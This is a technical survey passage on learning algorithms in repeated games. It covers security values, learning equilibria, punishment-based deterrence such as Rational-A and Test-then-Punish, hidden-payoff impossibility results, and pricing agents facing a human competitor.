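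An opponent's self-interest does not protect a learner if the opponent is indifferent between outcomes. If Column always receives 1 but its choice determines whether Row receives 100 or 1, Column can limit Row to 1 without reducing its own payoff. Assuming that opponents are self-interested also excludes faulty and malicious programs.

The most common benchmark is v itself. *Survey of Self-Play in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists one such criterion, "safety regret", which compares a player's payoff with its security value. Kuminov and Tennenholtz, in *As Safe As It Gets*, present a polynomial-time algorithm that obtains nearly the security value in an initially unknown multi-stage game. The player needs to observe only the current state and its own actions and payoffs, but the game must include an action that resets it.

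This benchmark does not measure how much the learner has lost, so regret matching passes it even in the game with the 500 payoff.

### Finding the best reply to an unknown opponent

A more ambitious benchmark is the most the learner could have earned against its actual opponent. No algorithm can always reach it, because the first action may already be a mistake. Brafman and Tennenholtz describe two opponents in a Prisoner's Dilemma. One cooperates forever if the learner's first action is to cooperate, and otherwise defects forever. The other does the reverse, so no first action is right against both. With the running example's payoffs, a learner that opens correctly can defect from then on and earn 5 per round, while one that opens wrongly can earn only 1.

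Because such opponents may seem too unforgiving to matter, *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) considers "open-ended" partners, against whom no mistake does permanent harm. If the learner commits to one of its candidate strategies, its long-run payoff from then on does not depend on earlier play. Fictitious play is open-ended towards fixed actions in fully cooperative games, because a partner using it eventually changes its action, though it may do so slowly.

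Open-endedness is still not enough. Loftin and Oliehoek use a coordination game with N actions, where N is at least 3 and the players earn 1 for matching and 0 otherwise. For every learning algorithm, they construct an open-ended partner against whom the learner's average payoff falls short of the best fixed action's by at least

½ × [(N − 2)/N − δ]²,

where δ can be any small positive number. The shortfall is about 0.06 with three actions, 0.32 with ten, and approaches 0.5 as the number of actions grows. The partner keeps lengthening the time for which the learner must stick to one action before the partner's behaviour settles. The learner can never tell whether an action has failed or just needs more time.

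Learners can match the best candidate strategy if a fixed number of rounds is always enough to evaluate each candidate. This assumption excludes partners that use ordinary fictitious play, since their reaction time grows with the length of the game. Liu and colleagues also find that, in the worst case, regret against adaptive opponents grows in proportion to the number of rounds. They obtain better guarantees by restricting how both players' strategies can depend on past play.

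### When the other player's payoffs are hidden

Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that under imperfect monitoring, some classes of games have no "efficient" learning equilibrium, meaning one in which both players also soon earn about as much as in a Nash equilibrium of the stage game. Their proof uses two games. The first is

| Game X | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 6, 9 | 0, 1 |
| Bottom | 5, 11 | 1, 10 |

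and the second is

| Game Y | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 6, 0 | 0, 100 |
| Bottom | 5, −100 | 1, 500 |

Row's payoffs are the same in both games. Column's dominant action is Left in X and Right in Y, so the only equilibrium is (Top, Left) in X and (Bottom, Right) in Y. Row's equilibrium payoff of 6 in X is the highest it can get, as is Column's 500 in Y. Players using an efficient algorithm must therefore play the equilibrium of whichever game they are in almost every round.

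Suppose the game is X, but Column does what the algorithm would tell it to do in Y. Row sees the same actions and receives the same payoffs as it would in Y, so play ends up at Bottom and Right. Column, acting purely out of self-interest, earns 10 instead of 9, a gain of 11 per cent, while Row earns 1 instead of 6, a loss of five sixths. Rowena used the same trick on Colin, but his algorithm ignored her payoffs, whereas Row cannot observe Column's.

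Bajaj and colleagues use a pair of games with the same structure but a larger gain for the deviator, which earns 10 in self-play and 10(c + 1) by playing as if it were in the other game. They conclude that, under imperfect monitoring, there are games for which no algorithm is c-rational for any constant c.

The proof assumes that self-play converges to the equilibrium of each game. Without this assumption, the conclusion is false for games with a fixed number of actions. Suppose the prescribed algorithm tosses a fair coin in every round of a two-action game. Let a and b be a player's expected payoffs from its two actions against a coin-tossing opponent. The player earns (a + b)/2 in self-play and at most the larger of a and b by deviating. Since both are positive, the larger is less than a + b, so the rationality ratio is below 2. Coin tossing is therefore 2-rational in every two-action game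 with positive payoffs, even for players who observe nothing. With n actions per player, choosing uniformly at random is n-rational by the same argument.

The proof shows that an algorithm cannot be c-rational under imperfect monitoring if it always reaches the stage-game equilibrium in self-play. This limit is important because designers usually want a learning algorithm to reach equilibrium, and few would accept one that tosses a coin instead.

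Brafman and Tennenholtz avoid this problem by including equilibrium payoffs in their definition. Without that requirement, their two games do have a learning equilibrium. The players can alternate between Top–Left and Bottom–Right, which gives Column an average of 9.5 in X and 250 in Y. If Column deviates, Row plays Top forever, which limits Column to 9 in X and 100 in Y. If Row deviates, Column plays Right forever, which limits Row to 1 instead of 3.5. Neither player gains by deviating, and Row does not need to know which game it is in. However, Row earns 3.5 in X instead of its equilibrium payoff of 6.

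Hidden payoffs cause no difficulty in zero-sum or common-interest games, because a player can infer the other's payoff from its own. For common-interest games, Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that an efficient learning equilibrium exists even if each player sees only its own actions and payoffs.

Similar limits apply when one player knows more about the game from the start. *Is Knowledge Power?* (Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) studies repeated games in which one player knows which game it is in and the other has only an imperfect signal. Each player chooses a learning algorithm, and there is always an equilibrium pair of algorithms that gives the informed player its Stackelberg value. For some distributions of games, however, no equilibrium pair gives the other player its own expected Stackelberg value. Either that player never learns enough about the game, or it cannot exploit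 what it learns, because if it did, the informed player would have switched to an algorithm that kept the other player from learning.

### Learners that see only their own payoffs

Shah and Marden also prove limits on every algorithm whose learners see only their own actions and payoffs. Their theorems concern the players' total payoff in "interdependent" games, where every group of players can affect the payoff of someone outside it.

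In their Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 0.5, while a lone defector gets 0.8 and the other player gets 0. A deviator can get the 0.8 without a new algorithm if the prescribed one lets it change a single parameter, which controls how reluctant it is to settle for a low payoff. Doubling this parameter doubles the weight of the deviator's payoff in the sum that the algorithm maximises. Mutual cooperation then scores 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.5, and the outcome in which only the deviator defects scores 0 + 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, so the algorithm favours the deviator's defection.

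With three players, a deviator can do great damage by always playing the action that everyone wants it to play. These are the payoffs to players 1, 2 and 3 when player 3 chooses B:

| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: A | 0, 0.1, 0 | 0, 0.9, 0.1 |
| Player 1: B | 0.1, 0, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0 |

The highest total payoff in the game is 1.0, when player 1 chooses A and the others choose B. Self-play reaches this outcome. If player 3 instead plays B in every round without learning, player 1's payoff depends only on its own action. Player 1 settles on B, which gives it 0.1 instead of 0, and player 2's best response is then also B. The total falls to 0.2, and player 2's payoff falls from 0.9 to 0.1. Neither of the other players is hostile to player 2. Player 1 is following the prescribed algorithm, and player 3 lowers its own payoff by not learning.

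Shah and Marden prove that no algorithm with this little information can avoid such failures in every interdependent game. An algorithm that always led the players to the highest total payoff when player 3 is stuck on B would have to make player 1 learn A in the game above. But if the payoffs in the cell where player 1 plays A and player 2 plays B change from (0, 0.9, 0.1) to (0, 0, 0.1), the highest total requires player 1 to choose B. Player 1 still gets 0 from A and 0.1 from B, so it cannot tell the two games apart. The same argument applies to maximising the total payoff of the two remaining players. The theorem also covers a deviator that acts at random, but that part is trivial, since no algorithm can keep play at mutual cooperation if one player defects half the time.

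Their second impossibility theorem concerns incentives. Suppose an algorithm maximises the total payoff in self-play in every interdependent game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a deviator can run the same algorithm but feed it false payoffs:

| Outcome | True payoffs: deviator, learner | Payoff the deviator enters | Apparent total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| Only the learner defects | 0, 0.8 | 0 | 0.80 |
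| Only the deviator defects | 0.8, 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Both defect | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.21 |

The algorithm behaves as it would if these false payoffs were real, so it leads the players to the outcome with the highest apparent total. The deviator earns 0.8 instead of 0.5. The learner gets 0, although it could have secured 0.2 by always defecting. Therefore, no such algorithm can remove the incentive to deviate in every game.

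This conclusion would hold even if the players could observe more. If the false payoffs were the true payoffs of a second game, an algorithm that maximised the total there would give the learner 0 in self-play. That is below its security value of 0.2, so the learner itself would gain by switching to always defect. Brafman and Tennenholtz allow side payments between players for this reason when they aim for the highest total. In the original Prisoner's Dilemma, limited information does matter. Mutual cooperation gives both players more than their security values, so a learner that could detect the deviation could deter it by threatening to defect.

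The second game also shows that no algorithm can both guarantee its user the security value in every game and maximise the total payoff in self-play in every game. The learner in *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning* is secure in all matrix games, whatever the other players do, and efficient in self-play in a very large set of them, though not all.

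## Algorithms proved to make deviation unprofitable

An algorithm cannot be perfectly rational if it gives a player less than its security value v in self-play. If it gives the player at least v, a threat can remove the gain from deviating. The players follow an agreed plan, and if one of them leaves it, the other switches to minimax punishment for the rest of the game, which holds the deviator's long-run payoff to v. More generally, the folk theorem states that any average payoffs the players can reach together are the payoffs of some Nash equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game, provided each player gets at least its security value.

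In the running Prisoner's Dilemma example, where v is 1, the threat of punishment supports both mutual cooperation, which gives each player 3, and plans with unequal payoffs. If Column always cooperates and Row cooperates only every second round, Row averages 4 and Column averages 1.75. Column still has no reason to deviate, because punishment would cut its payoff to 1.

The theorem assumes that the players know the game, but a learner may have to punish before it knows its opponent's payoffs. If the plan calls for random actions, the learner also has to judge from a sample of play whether the opponent has deviated from it.

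### Efficient learning equilibrium

Brafman and Tennenholtz show how to punish in a game that is still partly unknown. They consider games in which each player has k actions and every payoff lies between 0 and a maximum R. A pair of learning algorithms is an efficient learning equilibrium if, for every ε > 0 and every δ between 0 and 1, there is a number of rounds T, polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and k, such that two conditions hold in every game of this kind and for every t ≥ T:

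- If both players follow the algorithms, each player's expected average payoff over t rounds is at least its payoff in some Nash equilibrium of the stage game, minus ε.
- If a player deviates in round l, its average payoff by round l + t is at most ε higher than it would have been without the deviation, except with probability δ.

The time limit excludes punishments that take effect only after an astronomical number of rounds. With long-run payoffs alone, these would count as deterrents, although few players would care about them.

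The algorithm that meets this definition starts with k² rounds of joint exploration. Row plays its first action k times, then its second action k times, and so on, while Column cycles through all its actions k times. Every pair of actions is played once, so under perfect monitoring both players learn both payoff tables. Each then computes a Nash equilibrium of the stage game, using a shared rule to choose if there are several, and plays its part in every later round.

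After exploration, neither player needs to watch the other, because if one keeps playing its part of a stage-game equilibrium whatever happens, the other cannot gain by deviating from its own part. The threat is there to stop a player from hiding part of its payoff table during the exploration rounds.

If Row deviates during exploration, Column fills every unknown cell of Row's payoff table with 0, the lowest possible payoff. It then plays the mixed strategy that minimises Row's best payoff in this provisional table. When play reaches an unknown cell, Column enters the true payoff and recomputes its strategy.

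In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the schedule tells Row to cooperate twice and then defect twice. Suppose Row instead defects in round 2, when Column is also defecting. Column then knows only that Row gets 3 from mutual cooperation and 1 from mutual defection, and it treats Row's other two payoffs as zero. If they were zero, Column's best punishment would be to cooperate a quarter of the time, which would hold Row to 0.75 per round. But Row actually gets 5 when it defects and Column cooperates, so at first it can earn 2 per round on average by defecting. The first time Row gets the 5, Column sees it and switches to defecting in every round, and Row earns 1 per round from then on.

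The same reasoning works in every game. The provisional payoffs are never higher than the true ones, so the provisional table's value to Row is never above v. Row can beat that value only by reaching a new cell, which can happen at most k² times and gains Row at most R each time. Over T rounds, Row's expected total payoff is therefore at most vT + k²R, and its average exceeds v by at most k²R/T. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this excess is at most 0.1 after 200 rounds.

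The published proof covers actual as well as expected payoffs and uses much cruder bounds. Its constants give a T of about 5 × 10²² rounds for the same game and ε. That is still polynomial in the size of the game, as the theorem requires, but it does not indicate how long punishment takes in practice.

A deviator therefore gets at most v in the long run, and every Nash equilibrium gives each player at least v, so the algorithm is perfectly rational in every game with positive payoffs. Bajaj and colleagues point out that Brafman and Tennenholtz assume a uniform bound on payoffs. The bound affects how long the punishment takes, but the punisher never has to know it, so the long-run result holds without it.

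The price of this result is that the players earn only what a stage-game equilibrium gives them, which is 1 each in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Brafman and Tennenholtz also describe a version that aims for the highest total payoff and uses side payments to keep both players willing. Take this game:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 7, 0 | 1, 5 |
| Down | 1, 0 | 1, 5 |

The players' total payoff is highest when Row plays Up and Column plays Left, but Column then gets nothing. Column can guarantee itself 5 by playing Right, and Row can guarantee itself 1. If Row pays Column 5.5 per round, Row keeps 1.5 and Column gets 5.5, each 0.5 above its security value. The formula in the published proof wrongly sets the payment at half of the joint surplus above the security values, which is 0.5 here and would leave Column far below 5. The correct payment is half the difference between the players'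 gains over their security values, (6 − (−5))/2 = 5.5. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the gains are equal, so cooperation needs no payment.

With three or more players, the others have to punish a deviator jointly, and they may need to coordinate random actions that the deviator can't predict. Halpern, Pass and Seeman solve this with public-key encryption in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (2013). The punishers use their moves in the game to exchange a secret random seed, from which they all generate the same sequence of joint actions. The method assumes that the deviator lacks the computing power to break the encryption.

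### Recovery from mistakes

An equilibrium of learning algorithms can fall apart after a single slip. Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2012), in *Robust Learning Equilibrium*, illustrate this with two possible games, in which each player sees only its own payoffs and only Column knows which game they are in. This is the first:

| | a | b | n |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 1 | 6, 0 | 0, 0 |
| b | 0, 6 | 5, 5 | 1, 0 |
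| n | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The second game swaps a and b and gives Row 0 instead of 1 when it plays b against n. The prescribed algorithm starts with a, alternates between a and b, and switches permanently to n after any unexpected payoff. Two players who follow it average 3 in either game, while a deviator averages at most 1, so the algorithms form a learning equilibrium.

If both players play n in round 1 by mistake, each sees an unexpected 0, and under the algorithm both then play n forever. In the first game, Row would do better to play b, which yields 1 against n, so following the algorithm is no longer an equilibrium after the mistake.

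A robust learning equilibrium rules this out. The prescribed algorithms must still form a learning equilibrium after any finite number of initial rounds in which the players may do anything. Ashlagi and colleagues extend the condition to faulty monitoring, where the players receive false information for a finite number of rounds. They also describe a family of bidding algorithms for repeated first-price auctions that meets the extended condition, even though bidders observe only the winning bid and how many bidders made it.

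Grim trigger is not robust in the Prisoner's Dilemma if each player reacts only to the other's defections. Suppose Row defects once by mistake and then returns to grim trigger. The rule requires Column to defect forever, but Column would earn 3 instead of 1 by ignoring the mistake, because Row keeps cooperating as long as Column never defects. A version in which both players defect forever after any defection, including their own, is robust. A single mistake still cuts their payoff by two thirds, because robustness requires only that nobody gains by deviating after a mistake, not that cooperation resumes.

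### Rational-A

Bajaj and colleagues want to keep existing learning algorithms but make deviation from them unprofitable. Their Rational-A adds exploration, a test and a threat to any algorithm A, such as regret matching.

Exploration follows a fixed schedule, as in an efficient learning equilibrium, so any departure is obvious. Afterwards, both players can calculate what A prescribes for each of them.

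The players then run A in epochs. At the start of epoch t, each calculates the probabilities that A prescribes for the other's actions. Both hold their own prescribed probabilities fixed for N_t rounds, and then each checks the other's play using cumulative frequencies, which are the share of rounds in which the other player chose action 1, then the share for actions 1 and 2 together, and so on. The test statistic is the largest gap between the observed and prescribed shares, and the threshold is 1/t. If A is deterministic, as fictitious play is, one round per epoch is enough, because a single wrong action reveals a deviation.

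For random actions, the epoch length is

N_t = c₁ × log(c₂t/γ) × t²,

where γ is the permitted probability of a false alarm and c₁ and c₂ are constants. With the values that Bajaj and colleagues used in their simulations (γ = 0.01, c₁ = 9/8 and c₂ = 8), the test becomes stricter as the epochs get longer:

| Epoch | Largest permitted gap | Rounds in the epoch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 34 |
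| 10 | 0.1 | about 1,010 |
| 100 | 0.01 | about 127,000 |

In epoch 10, for example, a player that should choose Left half the time can choose it between 40 and 60 per cent of the time without consequences.

The test is printed backwards in both the preprint and the journal version. As written, a player continues if the gap exceeds the threshold and punishes if it does not, which would punish opponents for following the algorithm. In the proof, a gap above the threshold triggers punishment, which is evidently the intended rule.

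A player that detects a deviation after exploration already knows the deviator's whole payoff table, so it plays the minimax strategy against the deviator forever. If the deviation comes during exploration, the player first chooses its actions uniformly at random until it knows what at least one of the deviator's actions earns against every reply. It then sets the unknown cells in the deviator's payoff table to 0 and punishes as in an efficient learning equilibrium.

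### The proof for Rational-A

The guarantee rests on a lemma about punishment. Let P be the deviator's minimax value if both players may use only pure strategies.

Lemma 1 states that deviation is unprofitable if P ≤ c × U_i(A, A). The journal version concludes that the algorithm is then "perfectly rational", but its inequality shows only that the algorithm is c-rational. In the preprint, c is 1, so the two properties are the same. Theorem 4 states that Rational-A is c-rational if the lemma's condition holds. It also states that if A converges to an equilibrium in self-play, Rational-A does too, with probability at least 1 − γ.

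A punished deviator earns at most v in the long run, v is never more than P, and P is at most c times the self-play payoff. Zeros in unknown cells can only lower the table's value to the deviator, so deviating early brings no advantage. In one of the preprint's test games, a player earned 66 by following the version based on fictitious play, 41.4 by deviating after exploration, and 10.4 by deviating during exploration.

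Using P makes the lemma's condition stricter than necessary. In the matching-pennies game where a player earns 1 or 0.01, P is 1, because a player that knows its opponent's pure action can always earn 1. The self-play payoff of regret matching is 0.505, so the condition fails for any c below 1.98. But the punisher mixes its actions and holds the deviator to v, which is also 0.505, so the deviator gains nothing. The proof also works with v in place of P, and then every no-regret algorithm meets the condition with c = 1 in every game, as long as running it in epochs does not reduce its self-play payoff.

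A deviator might also try to escape punishment by deviating indefinitely but always staying within the threshold. Bajaj and colleagues argue that such a player must end up doing what A prescribes, because the threshold tends to zero. Over the first 100 epochs (about 4.2 million rounds), a player that used its full allowance in every epoch could change about 61,000 actions, or 1.5 per cent of them. That share tends to zero as the game continues, so the direct gain per round does too, although the total gain may grow without limit.

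The argument has a gap, however, when A can settle at more than one equilibrium. The threshold in the first epoch is 1, which no difference between frequencies can exceed, so a player can do anything in that epoch without triggering punishment. This early play may determine where A later settles, so a deviator could steer A towards the equilibrium that gives it the highest payoff, then follow the rules and keep the gain forever. The theorem therefore needs an additional assumption, for example that A reaches the same long-run payoffs regardless of early play.

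False alarms are the opposite risk, since random play sometimes looks suspicious when nobody has deviated. A standard inequality for sampling error limits the probability of a false alarm in epoch t to

2 × exp(−2N_t/t²) = 2 × (γ/(c₂t))^(2c₁).

The printed proof multiplies one epoch's bound by the number of epochs instead of adding each epoch's own bound, and it reverses the condition on c₁ and c₂. The correct sum is finite whenever c₁ is above 1/2. With the constants from the simulations, the probability that a given player ever sets off a false alarm is below one in a million, far less than the permitted 1 per cent.

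When A is random, its draws can occasionally trigger punishment by accident, so A is not quite perfectly rational. A player could avoid these false alarms by replacing its random draws with a fixed schedule that has the right frequencies. If false alarms have probability γ, this could raise its payoff by a factor of up to 1/(1 − γ), or about 1.01 when γ is 0.01.

Rational-A also learns slowly if A is random, because A updates its probabilities only once per epoch, which is 100 times in those 4.2 million rounds. An algorithm that would settle after 10,000 updates on its own would need trillions of rounds inside Rational-A. This delay doesn't affect long-run payoffs, and the theorem doesn't limit it, though the definition of an efficient learning equilibrium would.

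### Statistical tests for impatient players

*Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) analyses how to detect deviations when players discount future payoffs, so that a payoff t rounds away counts for β^t of an immediate one, where β is between 0 and 1. The players agree on mixed strategies, observe only each other's actions, and switch permanently to a Nash equilibrium of the stage game when a test detects a deviation.

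If they could see each other's mixed strategies, the threat would work whenever

β ≥ (h − u)/(h − p),

where h is a player's highest payoff in the game, u its payoff under the plan and p its payoff during punishment. For mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, this requires β to be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. A test takes time, and a deviator can profit until it gives a result, so the players have to be more patient.

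The first of their two tests keeps a running score for each player, which starts at 1. After every round, the score is multiplied by

(estimated probability of the action the player took) / (prescribed probability of that action).

The estimate comes from the player's earlier actions plus one imaginary observation of each action, so that no probability is zero. For a player that follows the plan, the score behaves like a gambler's fortune at fair odds. It does not grow on average, so the probability that it ever reaches 200 is at most 1/200. With two players and a punishment threshold of 200, the probability of a false alarm is at most 1 per cent, however long the game lasts.

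Suppose a player should toss a fair coin between two actions but always takes the first. Its score after t rounds is 2^t/(t + 1), which passes 200 and reveals the deviation in round 12. If the player takes the first action 60 per cent of the time, detection typically takes around 400 rounds. Slower detection requires more patience. With h = 5, u = 3 and p = 1, β must be at least 0.945 if detection takes 12 rounds and 0.998 if it takes 400.

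Capitaine and colleagues do not try to detect arbitrarily small deviations, because these gain little. With payoffs between 0 and 1, a player that shifts at most a share ε of its probability to other actions gains at most ε. Larger deviations lead to punishment within a finite expected time, so no deviation gains more than ε plus the false-alarm probability.

That guarantee covers only deviators that use the same mixed strategy in every round. A deviator that changes its play over time can delay detection by first building up a good record. For example, if a player alternates strictly between its two actions for 100 rounds, its score falls to about 0.12. When it then switches to the first action for good, the test takes 47 rounds to detect it instead of 12.

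The second test removes this loophole by dividing the game into batches of equal length and comparing the action frequencies within each batch with the plan, ignoring earlier batches. A deviator can still rearrange its actions within a batch, but it gains only by getting good payoffs slightly earlier. This result holds for every kind of deviation. The threat of punishment is also credible after almost every history, because carrying out the punishment is itself an equilibrium.

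These advantages require the players to be extremely patient. With two players, two actions each and a permitted error of 0.1, the published formula gives batches of about 1.1 million rounds. The players must value a payoff one batch away at 99.4 to 99.7 per cent of an immediate one.

Every batch carries the same small risk of a false alarm, so if the plan involves random actions and the test is not too lenient, a wrongful punishment eventually happens with probability one. Discounting makes this tolerable, because it usually happens far in the future. But the rationality ratio uses the long-run payoff, which would fall to the punishment payoff because the punishment lasts forever. Rational-A avoids this by lengthening its epochs so that the total risk stays small.

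### What punishment costs the punisher

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, punishing is free, because defection is also the punisher's best reply to a defector. In other games the punisher pays for it. Suppose Row can work or burn the harvest, and Column can cooperate or grab:

| | Cooperate | Grab |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 3, 3 | 2, 6 |
| Burn | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1 |

The plan is for Row to work and Column to cooperate, which gives each player 3. If Row works whatever happens, Column can double its payoff by grabbing, and Row gets 2. If Row instead burns forever after the first grab, Column's long-run payoff from grabbing falls to 0.1, so grabbing becomes unprofitable. But Row's payoff also falls to 0.1, although it could guarantee itself 2 by working. The threat lowers Column's rationality ratio from 2 to 1 and Row's learner-side ratio from 0.67 to 0.03.

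Reverting to a Nash equilibrium, as in *Test-then-Punish*, rewards the deviation here, because the equilibrium is Work and Grab, which gives Column a payoff of 6.

Halpern and colleagues describe the general problem as one of empty threats. Once Column has grabbed, Row would do better to keep working than to burn, so Column may not believe that Row will burn. A program that cannot be changed during the game avoids this problem because it carries out its threat regardless. But if Column is faulty or indifferent to its own payoff, it will grab anyway, and the program will burn its own harvest forever without deterring Column.

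Limiting the length of punishment reduces the damage. Column gains 3 more by grabbing than by cooperating, and each round of burning lowers its payoff by 2.9. One round is therefore not quite enough to deter a grab, and two are more than enough. The smallest sufficient punishment is to burn for one round after each grab and for a second round with a probability of about 3.5 per cent.

| Row's response to each grab | Column's payoff if it always grabs | Row's payoff | Learner-side ratio |
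|---|---|---|---|
| Keep working | 6 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Burn once, sometimes twice | 3 | 1.03 | 0.34 |
| Burn twice | 2.07 | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| Burn forever | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.03 |

In this game, an algorithm that earns 3 in self-play can remove the whole gain from grabbing only if Row burns in at least 51 per cent of rounds against a constant grabber. This leaves Row with at most 1.03, so the learner-side ratio is at most 0.34. If the designer let Column gain up to 50 per cent, Row could burn in about a quarter of rounds, and the ratio would rise to 0.51.

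Limited punishment is also easier to believe, because a few rounds of burning do not reduce Row's long-run payoff if both players return to the plan afterwards. With discounting, those rounds do lower Row's payoff, and the players may need a further reason to carry out the punishment.

Algorithms that aim only for an equilibrium also have this problem. Two players using the algorithm of Brafman and Tennenholtz would explore this game and then settle on Work and Grab, where Row earns 2. But if a faulty Column program made a single wrong move during exploration, Row would treat it as a deviator and burn almost always from then on, losing 95 per cent of its self-play payoff.

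### Pricing agents and a human competitor

Sellers who keep prices high by threatening a price war face the same choice of how hard to punish. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) models a market in which N sellers repeatedly choose prices between 0 and 1. The lowest price wins the sale, and sellers who tie share it. Software agents play an equilibrium that keeps the price at 1. Then a human replaces one of them and uses a no-regret strategy instead. The human deviates without knowing about the threat or reacting to it as a forward-looking player would.

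With two sellers, each earns 0.5 per round at the agreed price. The human soon learns to undercut, which triggers the threat. Three different threats all make this deviation unprofitable, but their consequences differ. The figures assume a long game and very fine price steps:

| Agent's response to undercutting | Market price | Human's payoff | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
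| Charge 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Charge a random price between 1/2 and 1 | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.35 |

The agent's random price exceeds any level p between 1/2 and 1 with probability 1/(2p), so the human earns p × 1/(2p) = 0.5 from every price in that range. A small adjustment to the distribution makes a price just below 1 slightly more profitable for the human than the rest. The human charges that price and wins about half the sales, while the agent wins the others at lower prices. The agent keeps 69 per cent of its self-play payoff, compared with nothing under the other two threats.

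In larger markets, even the best-designed threat cannot keep prices high. Collina and colleagues prove that if the human replaces a seller whose profit is no more than the median in a market of N sellers, the average price falls to the order of (1 + ln N)/N. They also construct an equilibrium in which the price after the human arrives is (1 + ln N)/N, which is about 0.33 with ten sellers and 0.06 with a hundred. A typical seller earns little when many share the market, so to keep deviation unprofitable in equilibrium, the agents must hold a deviator to a similarly small payoff, and they can do that only by charging low prices much of the time. If M sellers switch to no-regret strategies, the price is at most about M/e^(M−1), or 0.09 with five, whatever the remaining sellers do.

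The restriction to typical sellers is needed because some equilibria give one seller most of the profit and threaten it only weakly. If the human replaces that seller, the price can stay close to 1. The price can also stay close to 1 if the agents know which seller has been replaced and what strategy the human uses, and choose a new equilibrium among themselves. They then no longer have to carry out the threats that kept a deviator's payoff low, so the price can stay high even if deviating from the original plan is profitable. Buyers benefit from the undercutting that the threats are meant to prevent, because it lowers the price they pay.

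## Algorithms proved to protect the learner's own payoff

In the harvest game, Row's threat to burn removed Column's reason to grab, but a Column that grabbed anyway cost Row almost everything. Another line of research takes deviation as given and tries to protect the learner's payoff, whether or not the deviator profits. The game of Chicken suits a comparison of these algorithms, because each player can gain by bullying the other:

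| | Column yields | Column dares |
|---|---|---|
| Row yields | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| Row dares | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

A player who always yields gets at least 1, and an opponent who always dares can prevent any player from getting more than 1, so the security value v is 1. Two players who take turns daring average 2.5 each. The payoffs in a cell never add up to more than 5, so both players can't average more than 2.5. For an algorithm that earns u = 2.5 in self-play, the bound v/u is 0.4.

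### Three criteria

Rob Powers and Yoav Shoham propose three requirements in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*. An algorithm must meet each one up to a small error ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, after a number of rounds polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the game:

- Targeted optimality: against any opponent in a class that the designer chooses, the learner earns as much as the best response to that opponent would.
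- Compatibility: in self-play, the learner earns at least its lowest payoff in any Nash equilibrium that is not Pareto-dominated by another. (One equilibrium Pareto-dominates another if it is better for some player and worse for none.)
- Safety: against any opponent at all, the learner earns its security value.

In a coordination game where one equilibrium gives each player 10 and another gives each player 1, compatibility requires a payoff of 10, more than safety does. In Chicken it adds nothing to safety, because no equilibrium dominates another and a player's worst equilibrium gives it 1, which safety already guarantees.

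Targeted optimality does not improve the worst case if the class includes every stationary opponent, meaning one that draws its action from the same distribution in every round. Minimax punishment is a stationary strategy, and the best response to it earns exactly v. Targeted optimality does raise the learner's payoff against some opponents in the class. In Chicken, the best response earns 4 against an opponent who always yields, 2 against one who tosses a fair coin, and 1 against one who always dares.

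### Switching between modes

Powers and Shoham meet the criteria for stationary opponents by combining three simple strategies. "Bully" commits to the Stackelberg strategy, the best-response strategy is modified fictitious play, and the maximin strategy is the learner's safest.

The algorithm opens with Bully for a fixed number of rounds. In a second trial period, if Bully's recent average falls short of the Stackelberg value, the algorithm switches with a small probability in each round to a best response to the opponent's past play. It then chooses a mode for the rest of the game:

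1. If the opponent's recent action frequencies are close to those in the opening rounds, it treats the opponent as stationary and plays a best response to the whole history.
2. Otherwise, if Bully has been earning its target, it keeps playing Bully.
3. Otherwise, it plays a best response to the opponent's most recent rounds.

Whenever the algorithm's average payoff falls more than a set tolerance below the security value v, it plays its maximin strategy for a block of rounds and then checks the average again. These blocks earn at least v per round in expectation, so over time they raise the average back toward v.

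In Chicken, two copies of the algorithm both start by daring and earn 0. Eventually one of them yields, which is the best response to constant daring. If the other keeps daring until its recent average payoff has recovered, it continues to dare permanently and earns 4, while the copy that yielded earns 1. Each copy is equally likely to yield first, so the expected self-play payoff is 2.5. An opponent that never yields limits the algorithm to 1, so the learner-side ratio is 1/2.5 = 0.4.

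The proof requires a number of rounds proportional to (b/ε)³/δ, where b is the range of payoffs and ε is the permitted error. Reducing ε tenfold multiplies the number of rounds by a thousand.

### Opponents with a memory

Tit-for-tat, which starts by yielding in Chicken, is not a stationary opponent. A learner that alternates between daring and yielding earns 4 and 1 in turn against it, or 2.5 on average, but the guarantee for stationary opponents is only 1.

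*A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems* (Powers, Shoham and Vu, 2006) extends the target class to opponents that react to the last k rounds. It also strengthens the self-play criterion by requiring copies to reach an outcome that is Pareto-efficient in the whole game, not just among its equilibria. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma, two copies of the earlier algorithm defect and earn 1 each, while two copies of the new one maximise their total payoff and earn 3 each. The guarantee against hostile opponents stays at 1, so the learner-side ratio falls from 1 to 1/3.

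These algorithms identify copies of themselves by a signal. Each copy plays one action for a long stretch and then another, a pattern that a stationary opponent is very unlikely to produce. With two players, two actions each, a tolerance of 0.1 and an error probability of 5 per cent, the proof requires about 1,150 rounds of each action. Copies then agree on a sequence of joint play and monitor their payoffs. If a supposed copy fails to do its part, the learner switches to its security strategy.

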